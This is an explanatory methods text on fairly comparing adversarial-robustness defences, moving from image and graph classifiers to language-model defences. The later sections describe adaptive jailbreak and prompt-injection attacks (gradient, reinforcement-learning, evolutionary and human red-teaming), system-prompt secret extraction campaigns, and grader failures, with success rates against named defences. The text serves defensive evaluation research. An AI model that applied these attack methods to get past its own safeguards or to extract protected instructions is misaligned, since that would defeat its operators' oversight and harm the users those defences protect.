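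Poor tuning of the defences can't easily explain this result. Many did poorly with their developers' settings, so the researchers tuned each one to be as robust as they could make it without changing its clean accuracy. They tuned the undefended network the same way, and they chose the seven defences before running any experiments. The main limitation is the data, which came mostly from two small citation graphs, and some defences did better on one than on the other.

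Running the same attack code with the same settings on every defence is fairer than reusing the same altered inputs, because the attack at least uses each defence's own gradients. AutoAttack works this way, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool of RobustBench. The result is easy to reproduce, and it measures robustness to an attacker who uses standard tools without changing them. Attacks adapted to each defence come closer to the worst case, but their strength depends on the evaluator's skill and persistence.

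It is best to report both a defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has reached. The RobustBench leaderboard already gives both, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). A large gap between the two shows that the defence interferes with standard attacks more than it removes adversarial examples.

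For adapted attacks, equal effort is easier to define by when the evaluator stops. The evaluator should keep working on each defence until the attack passes the same checks and further ideas stop lowering accuracy. They should then try every altered input that breaks one defence on all the others, which takes almost no extra work. When Mujkanovic and colleagues did this with their strongest attacks on the whole graph, the attack made for a defence was still the most effective against it in 15 of 16 cases, a good sign that they had adapted their attacks thoroughly.

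Comparing a new defence with an older one creates a further imbalance. Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the older defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack, so if its developers claimed 99% and later work reduced that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%. That is clearly right, but the older defence may have faced years of attacks by outsiders, while the new one has faced only attacks by its own developers. An attack by someone with no stake in the new defence would make the comparison fairer.

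### The baselines that a new defence must beat

The graph study shows why every comparison should include an undefended model. This model needs the same tuning as the defence. If the defence can refuse inputs, the undefended model also needs that option, using the confidence threshold described earlier. Including it also helps check the attack, which should reduce the undefended model's accuracy to about zero on image data.

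The second baseline is a well-trained robust model. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein list at ε = 8/255, the one by Mądry and colleagues ranked tenth, although its method dates from 2017 and the other papers from 2019 and 2020. Seven of the 15 networks below it were also less accurate on clean images, so adjusting for clean burden could not put them ahead. At least two of those seven came from attempts to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, where some loss of robustness may be acceptable. The other eight had higher clean accuracy, so a fair comparison would first have to match their clean burden to that of the Mądry model.

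A weak baseline can make almost any defence look good. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten networks from RobustBench's March 2026 list as reference data. One of them, from 2020, has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy, while Carmon and colleagues' 2019 network has 89.69% and 59.53%. A new defence with 85% and 50% would score higher than the first network on both measures and lower than the second. Carmon and colleagues used additional training data, so the baseline should also have access to the same data as the new defence.

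### Curves and rankings that cross

Accuracy at a single perturbation budget can hide how a defence behaves at others. If dᵢ is the smallest successful change that any attack found for input i, the robustness curve is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d_i>\varepsilon\big]$$

with dᵢ = 0 if the system is wrong without an attack and dᵢ = ∞ if every attack fails. PGD doesn't look for the smallest change, so Dong and colleagues repeat it at different budgets and use a binary search to find the smallest one at which it succeeds. A success at a small budget also counts at every larger one, so the curve can never rise.

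Two curves may cross more than once. In the study by Dong and colleagues, PGD adversarial training had higher clean accuracy than TRADES (87.3% compared with 84.9%). At ε = 8/255, under a version of PGD without a random start, TRADES was more accurate (56.8% compared with 48.3%). At ε = 0.15, PGD adversarial training was ahead again. The researchers used the same number of attack steps at every budget, so the second crossing could be partly due to the attack not finishing its search at the larger budget.

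Different summaries of a curve can also rank defences differently. Under the same attack, the median smallest change was 0.018 for RSE, the network with internal noise, and 0.016 for Convex, a network trained to have certificates. RSE looks more robust by that measure, but at 8/255 (about 0.031) Convex kept 34.3% accuracy and RSE kept 23.5%. Using the area under the curve avoids choosing one budget, but very different curves can have the same area, and the area depends on where the curve stops.

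The evaluator should choose the main budget from the threat model before seeing any results, run the paired test at that budget, and publish the whole curve for each defence. If the curves cross near that budget, the ranking of the defences applies only to a narrow range of attackers.

The same applies to curves of accuracy against number of queries. Suppose defence A keeps 70% accuracy after 1,000 queries per input and B keeps 60%, but after 10,000 queries A keeps 20% and B keeps 50%. A is the better choice only if the operator can limit every attacker to about 1,000 queries, including attackers who open several accounts.

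### A results table

The template below continues the invented comparison, with 1,000 test inputs, ε = 8/255 and every system set to a clean burden of 10%. An input counts towards robust accuracy if the system accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and refuses or correctly labels every altered version the attacks produced.

| | Undefended model with confidence threshold | Robust model | New defence |
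|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs refused | 6.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Clean inputs accepted but wrong | 4.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Clean burden B | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Robust accuracy, identical attacks | 0.3% | 45.1% | 58.0% |
| Robust accuracy, adapted attacks | 0.0% | 44.6% | 49.0% |
| Robust accuracy, worst case per input | 0.0% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| 95% interval for the worst case | 0.0% to 0.4% | 41.0% to 47.1% | 43.9% to 50.1% |
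| Difference from the robust model, in points | −44.0 (−47.1 to −40.9) | – | +3.0 (1.1 to 4.9) |
| Forced-refusal rate | 97.0% | – | 61.0% |
| Time spent adapting the attack | 1 day | 3 days | 9 days |

The worst-case intervals for the robust model and the new defence overlap, but the paired interval for their difference is entirely above zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the general point that a single error bar per model can't serve every comparison, so the table needs an interval for the difference. The normal approximation works badly for single percentages near 0% or 100%, so the table uses Wilson intervals instead, as does *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters for language models. For 0 successes in 1,000, the normal approximation would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval reaches 0.4%.

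In this example, the new defence leads the robust model by 12.9 points under identical attacks but by only 3.0 in the worst case. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate the improvement.

### What to publish

Other researchers need enough material to rerun the evaluation and try to break the defence. Carlini and colleagues report that the 2018 re-evaluation by Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rewriting defences as attacking them. The following items would save most of that work:

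- The code for the defence and every attack, with its dependencies and a one-line command that runs the complete defence on a single input.
- The weights of the exact model that the evaluator attacked. A retrained copy may behave differently.
- The thresholds, the calibration data and any reference examples that a detector uses.
- All attack settings, including steps, step sizes, restarts, queries and random seeds, and how the evaluator chose them.
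- The failed attacks, with a sentence on why each seemed promising. They show how hard the evaluator tried and save others from repeating them.
- The original and altered inputs, with each system's result on every one, so that others can check the size of the changes and run their own paired tests.

The main results table should be short. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few varied, carefully adapted attacks to a long list of similar ones, so the failed attacks can go in an appendix.

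Published adversarial inputs also give later developers a quick first test, and Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered graphs for this purpose. If one of these graphs removes a new defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust in the worst case. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN would have partly passed a test made from the graphs designed for the other systems, although an attack designed for it reduced its score to 0.02.

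## Applying the protocol to language-model defences

The two main attacks on language models are jailbreaks, which come from the user, and prompt injections, which someone else hides in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for the user. Developers defend against both by adding instructions to the model's prompt, training it on known attacks, or filtering its inputs and outputs. Evaluators can compare these defences much as they compare image defences, but they have to replace several parts of the method.

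| Part of the comparison | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean burden | Clean images refused or mislabelled | Harmless requests refused, ordinary tasks not completed |
| Limit on the attacker's changes | Perturbation budget ε | No agreed limit |
| Successful attack | Wrong label | Harmful or unauthorised output, as judged by a person, a program or another model |
| Score for query attacks | Class probabilities | Token probabilities, a filter's confidence or a grader's rating |
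| Strong default attack | PGD | None |

A token is a word or part of a word, and a grader is a model that rates another model's responses.

The biggest difference from evaluating image defences is the lack of an ε, a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains that image researchers set this limit because the correct answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right. But a chatbot should never give harmful instructions, whatever the prompt, so it doesn't matter how close the attacker's prompt is to some original.

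Evaluators can still limit which text the attacker controls, its length and the number of attempts. For a prompt injection, the threat model might allow the attacker to write the body of one email, up to 2,000 characters, and try 1,000 versions. Evaluators then plot attack success against the number of attempts instead of accuracy against ε.

### Why gradients work poorly on text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attacker with the weights can compute how the loss changes with those numbers. If the current token has embedding e and a possible replacement has embedding e′, the gradient predicts that the replacement will change the loss by

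$$L(e')-L(e)\;\approx\;\nabla L(e)\cdot(e'-e)$$

The gradient reliably predicts the change in loss only when the replacement token's embedding e′ is close to the current embedding e, and the available tokens are often far apart. Suppose each embedding is a single number u, the loss is L(u) = u − u², and the attacker wants a high loss. The current token is at 0, where the slope is 1, and the possible replacements are at 0.4 and 1.5. The gradient predicts gains of 0.4 and 1.5, so the attacker would choose the token at 1.5. That token actually lowers the loss by 0.75, while the one at 0.4 raises it by 0.24. On an image, PGD would take a small step and compute a new gradient, but here there is no token between 0 and 0.4.

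Gradient attacks on text therefore use the gradient only to suggest replacements, then test many of them on the model. The best-known of these attacks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*. That is 256,000 queries, whereas a typical PGD run takes 100 gradient steps.

The loss is also a problem, because no formula measures whether a response is harmful. Attackers usually maximise the probability that the response begins with an agreement to help, but a response can begin that way and contain nothing harmful. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

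A failed gradient attack on text is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. When a score-query attack beats PGD on an image classifier, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking. This warning sign is unreliable for text, because query attacks often beat gradient attacks there even when nothing masks the gradients.

### Twelve defences under adapted attacks

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences and chose the attacks for each one from four families:

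- Gradient attacks, which they used only on one defence, RPO.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking language model makes five attempts per session, receives a score for each, and learns from many sessions which kinds of text work.
- Evolutionary search, in which one language model writes new versions of the most promising attacks and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries.
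- Human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. The next table gives the highest rates reported in the paper's text for the automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions, marks trusted text or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
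| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor about 90% or more, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden checks | Gives the model a secret test task and looks for interference | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |

The results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show how misleading fixed attacks can be. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, a fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the 1% comes from using Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time.

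The figure of more than 95% doesn't hold for every model either. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. A drop of 28 points over 80 scenarios is unlikely to be chance, so Spotlighting probably did slow this attack on this model, although the paper concludes that prompting defences add no robustness. The researchers expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini.

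The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a dummy task and checks whether it takes the same actions. The researchers report that, on one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

The human attackers together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, compared with 69% for the search. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the search ran once. The best person who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search. The share of successful submissions is also a poor measure. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part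 and what they had learned.

The researchers left out defences in which the model fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Such a defence would certainly stop the attack in most of their scenarios, because the hidden instructions can't change the plan. These defences suit only some tasks and can make the model less useful, but without testing them, the study doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

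Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar result on a smaller scale in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

### Did the study compare defences at equal cost?

*The Attacker Moves Second* warns against ranking the 12 defences by its results, because it followed each original paper's test procedure and the procedures differ. For the defences on AgentDojo, it also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, but it didn't tune the defences to make that number equal. Filters in particular ran at thresholds that stopped the agent from completing many of these tasks.

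The study's figures still allow a rough correction. Suppose an operator always refuses a randomly chosen share of tasks, with the share set so that it loses as many completed tasks as a given defence does. Random refusal would leave an attack success rate of A₀ × U/U₀, where A₀ is the attack success rate without a defence, and U₀ and U are the shares of tasks completed without and with the defence. The table compares this rate with the search results on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

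| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Random refusal at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | – |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 97% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 79% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 78% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 53% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 53% |

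PIGuard has the lowest attack success rate, but the agent completes only about half as many tasks with it. Refusing the same share of tasks at random would have been safer. This is also true on two of the other three models, but on GPT-5 Mini PIGuard did slightly better than random refusal (49% compared with 56%). Protect AI and PIGuard reduce task completion equally on Gemini, so they can be compared directly, and PIGuard is clearly better. These estimates are approximate because the researchers measured task completion on all of AgentDojo but ran the attacks on only part of it. They also excluded some attacks that could not work against Protect AI.

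### How many rounds are enough?

Attackers who can see a model's responses can learn from their failures. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much this helps, using a benchmark presented at ICML 2026 in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers earlier rounds, but the defender starts afresh each time. The researchers ran 945 contests across 21 scenarios, using three models as both attackers and defenders.

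| Defending model | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give a slightly different range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at the last round, so none of these figures is a worst case.

More attempts alone might explain the increase, so the researchers also tested an attacker with 15 attempts but no memory of them. Across three scenarios, it succeeded in none of 36 contests, while the attacker with a memory succeeded in 13. In another test, letting the defender remember the conversation reduced the attack success rate from 57% of contests to 31%. An evaluation therefore has to specify what each side remembers. If a real attacker can open a new chat at any time, the evaluator should test the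 defender without a memory.

Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful attacks and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different model. The low success rate on a different model helps explain why collections of old attacks make new defences look strong. The failures on the same model mean that one success during the search may be partly luck, so evaluators should rerun saved attacks on text models, as they do on randomised image defences.

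Fifteen rounds can be far too few. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three invented secrets in a model's instructions and ran an adaptive attacker that made ten attempts per round. They scored leaks from 0 to 1, mostly by how many secrets a response revealed. After 25 rounds, no defence had reached 0.9, the score they treated as critical. When they continued, five defences broke:

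| Defence | Round in which it broke | Attempts by the end of that round |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the user's input | 39 | 390 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking of instructions by priority | 247 | 2,470 |
| Rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 | 2,770 |

The paper warns against tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, but even 100 rounds would have missed the last two failures. The leak scores also stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. With PGD, a curve that has been flat for half the run usually means that more steps won't help, but a flat curve is much weaker evidence of that for these attacks.

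Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but when they combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attempts produced a worst score of 0.10, which is too low for even one complete secret. They appear to have run most of the long campaigns only once, so the order of the defences in the table could easily change if the campaigns were repeated. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing and that the paper recommends.

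### Measuring false refusals

To measure a chatbot's clean burden, evaluators should report its refusal rates separately for ordinary and borderline harmless requests. Ordinary requests should come from the people who will use the system, because a threshold set on curated prompts can produce several times as many false alarms on real ones. Borderline requests resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process or how a historical poisoning was detected.

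Averaging the refusal rates on the two sets is meaningful only if the weights match real use. In an invented example, filter A refuses 0.2% of ordinary requests and 30% of borderline ones, while filter B refuses 1% and 5%. If 1% of users' requests are borderline, A refuses 0.5% overall and B refuses 1.0%. If 5% are borderline, A refuses 1.7% and B refuses 1.2%. B refuses fewer requests overall once more than about 3% are borderline, so a general chatbot and a service for toxicologists might need different filters.

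*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a well-designed borderline set, which pairs each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, so a filter can't do well just by recognising topics. The paper counts an attack as successful only if it passes both the input and output filters and produces harmful content, much like the joint criterion for image detectors. However, 417 harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low refusal rate.

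Xin and colleagues found that nearly every jailbreak method they tested could be detected by at least one filter, and suggested that earlier studies exaggerated the danger. But the attacks targeted the model, not the filters, so the filters were tested only against static attacks. An operator who ran all the filters together would also get the false refusals of every filter.

The undefended model may already refuse some harmless requests, so evaluators should send the same requests to both versions and count those that only the defended model refuses. People should check a sample of the responses, because a response can be polite and on topic without answering the question. For agents, evaluators should measure completed tasks with and without an attack, because if a defence stops work at every suspicious email, an attacker could force the agent to refuse tasks by sending one.

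Few of these adaptive studies test defences on both attacks and ordinary requests. Deep and colleagues report no test on ordinary requests. Jain and colleagues report one, from a competition in which teams built defences around the same small model. Attackers' success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between defences. On ordinary tasks, the median team gave a helpful answer 96.6% of the time at the first attempt and 99.1% when allowed up to three attempts. These figures suggest that most teams didn't get their security by refusing everything. But the ordinary tasks came from the development scenarios, and the results included earlier versions of the defences, so they don't give a matched comparison.

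### When the grader is wrong

Most jailbreak studies use a grader to decide which responses are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses. One was a classifier trained for this task, and the others were small chat models given a short grading instruction. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

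| Grader | Precision | Recall | Attack success it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

A developer could therefore report a success rate of 53% or 3% for the same responses. These results show why researchers need to test their own graders, but not that chat models are always poor graders, because Gao didn't tune the instructions and larger models might grade much better.

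Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision. That ignores missed harm, and precision also changes with the share of responses that are harmful. It is better to use the grader's recall t and its false-positive rate f. If the true success rate is A, the grader reports R = tA + f(1 − A), so

$$A=\frac{R-f}{t-f}$$

For the HarmBench classifier on these responses, t is 97% and f is 16%. Suppose the classifier flags 18% of the responses from a strong defence. Multiplying that by precision gives 15%, but the formula gives only about 2.5%, because most of the flagged responses would be false positives. The evaluator has to measure t and f on responses from the same defence under the same attack, since a plain refusal is much easier to grade than a vague half-answer.

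A grader's false positives also add up when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with 6,642 human labels. It examined only responses that one grader had already flagged as harmful. By its counts, people agreed with the grader in about 22% of cases, although the paper prints the percentages the wrong way round. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced subset.

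For that result, the researchers selected responses that had already fooled one grader. The same graders would probably be right far more often on a random sample, which would include many obvious refusals. But an attack that keeps trying until a grader accepts a response selects responses the same way, so the result applies directly to attacks with many attempts. Researchers should check the successes themselves before reporting them, as they did for *The Attacker Moves Second*.

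Evaluators should also check a sample of the failures, because graders can miss harm. When Gao put harmless text around harmful responses, at least one version changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of the cases that the chat-model graders had judged correctly. A defence that only makes the model sound more cautious could therefore look effective even if the harmful content stays the same.

Results can also mislead when the grader resembles the defence. Rando and colleagues warn that an output filter similar to the grader can score almost perfectly without being effective on prompts where the grader fails. For example, Deep and colleagues tested a filter that blocks responses containing text from the secret instructions, and their scoring program checks for the same kind of match. The filter had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attempts, but the researchers acknowledge that neither the filter nor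 the program would detect a secret in a different form. The result is good evidence that the filter stops exact copies, but it doesn't measure other kinds of leak.

### Has a defence failed if breaking it is expensive?

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes attackers with a lot of computing power, because it evaluates whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. It accepts defences that rely on attacks needing a lot of computation only if the amount needed is infeasible, as in cryptography. By that standard, a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can break in a day offers no real security.

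One reason to limit the attacker's budget is that most security measures only raise the attacker's costs, and operators pay for them anyway. Another is that, with unlimited attempts, many language models would eventually produce something harmful however good the defence is. These models choose each token at random, with no token excluded, so every possible response has some probability.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, show how to compare attacks that use the same amount of compute. They measure compute in arithmetic operations and divide it between improving the prompt and drawing more responses. Drawing more responses raised success by up to 37 percentage points for the same compute, and it could change which model looked safest. Part of this gain may come from grading errors, because they took the highest StrongREJECT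 rating over many responses. Schwinn and colleagues had selected responses with a version of that grader, and people often judged those responses harmless.

Cost also depends on whether an attacker can reuse a successful attack. If finding it costs D, each later attempt costs c and works with probability p, and the attacker uses it successfully m times, the average cost per success is

$$\frac{D}{m}+\frac{c}{p}$$

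Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to find and $0.02 per try, and works 67% of the time. Each success costs about $10 if the attacker uses it successfully 1,000 times, but $10,000 if every target needs a new search. The replay results by Jain and colleagues suggest that reuse is realistic against the same model but much less so against others.

The dispute makes little difference for most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, because few operators would consider the number of queries needed to break them large. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search against a defended system took between 14 and 46 queries, compared with 13 without a defence.

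When a defence is expensive to break, whether it has failed depends on what the developer claimed. A defence that costs $10,000 per success to break has failed as a worst-case defence, but it may still protect a shop's chatbot from people seeking a refund they aren't owed. In that case, the developer should state the attacker's budget that the defence is meant to withstand, and the evaluator should publish the curve of attack success against cost. The stated budget needs regular review, because better attacks and cheaper computing can make the same defence less expensive to break.
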